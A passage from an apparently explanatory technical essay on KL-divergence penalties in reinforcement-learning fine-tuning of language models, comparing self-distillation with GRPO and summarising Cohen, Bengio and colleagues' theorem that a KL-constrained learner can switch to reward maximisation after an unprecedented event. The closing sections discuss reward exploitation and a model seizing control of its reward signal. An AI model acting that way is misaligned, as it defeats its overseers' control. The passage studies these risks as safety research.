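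The models trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, self-distillation with a fixed teacher reached 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the base model. By the end, its mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use accuracy was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the base model. When the teacher was updated quickly from the student, the model collapsed after the third stage. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

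Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a result about the policy nearest to the base model at a given success rate, which is the policy Jeffrey conditioning gives. Any other policy with that success rate has a larger projection KL, and the excess equals its KL divergence from the nearest policy. In the example with four scores, the excess is 0.213 − 0.192 = 0.021 nats. A teacher that has seen a particular solution adds to this excess by favouring that solution's wording and style over equally correct alternatives.

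The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and four times as many questions per batch, and either could have increased the drift. The theory still implies that developers should check the excess divergence. A model may reach the engineer's range while also learning the engineer's favourite phrases, and the excess divergence would reveal that even if P(flaw) is exactly right.

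### The KL penalty in current practice

Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty as of 2026. The usual version is projection KL from a fixed reference model, estimated from the trained model's own outputs. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) also describe this direction as standard. But Luo and colleagues note that DAPO and GSPO, two recent successors to GRPO, drop the penalty so that models can learn more.

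Researchers are also trying other divergences, because a model can exploit errors in its reward model while staying fairly close to the reference model in KL. One candidate adds a chi-squared term to projection KL. This term strongly discourages large increases in the probability of rare outputs. The derivative f′ gives the rate at which the penalty grows as an output's probability rises. For an output 100 times as probable as under the reference model, f′ is about 5.6 for projection KL and about 204 for the combined measure. If the reward treats all flaw reports alike, however, the optimum under either measure preserves the odds between those reports, as with a single range.

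### When the base model is not a safe place to stay

A model could follow the projection rule perfectly and still behave badly, because the rule preserves whatever the base model learned about matters the overseer did not mention. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop this worry in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* for models whose base has learned to imitate trusted people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never delete a log file, but the imitator gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the model sometimes deletes a log file and they never do.

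Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator in a situation it has never met. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the imitator must keep giving the second hypothesis some weight. If, for illustration, describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. A reinforcement learner could then switch to maximising reward with at most 20 bits of KL divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime. This bound does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps very slowly, by making simple unprecedented events rarer.

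The theorem matters most if the reward is flawed and getting near-maximal reward would require something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Real networks only approximate an ideal Bayesian imitator, but Cohen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned language model exploited its base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

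They argue that replacing KL with total variation distance would make matters worse, even if the base model imitated the trusted people perfectly. Total variation distance imposes only a small penalty when an action's probability rises from zero to 1 in 1,000, whereas KL's penalty can be large enough to prevent the increase. They propose instead changing the base model so that it asks a person for help when uncertain what the trusted people would do. The ideal version requires too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.
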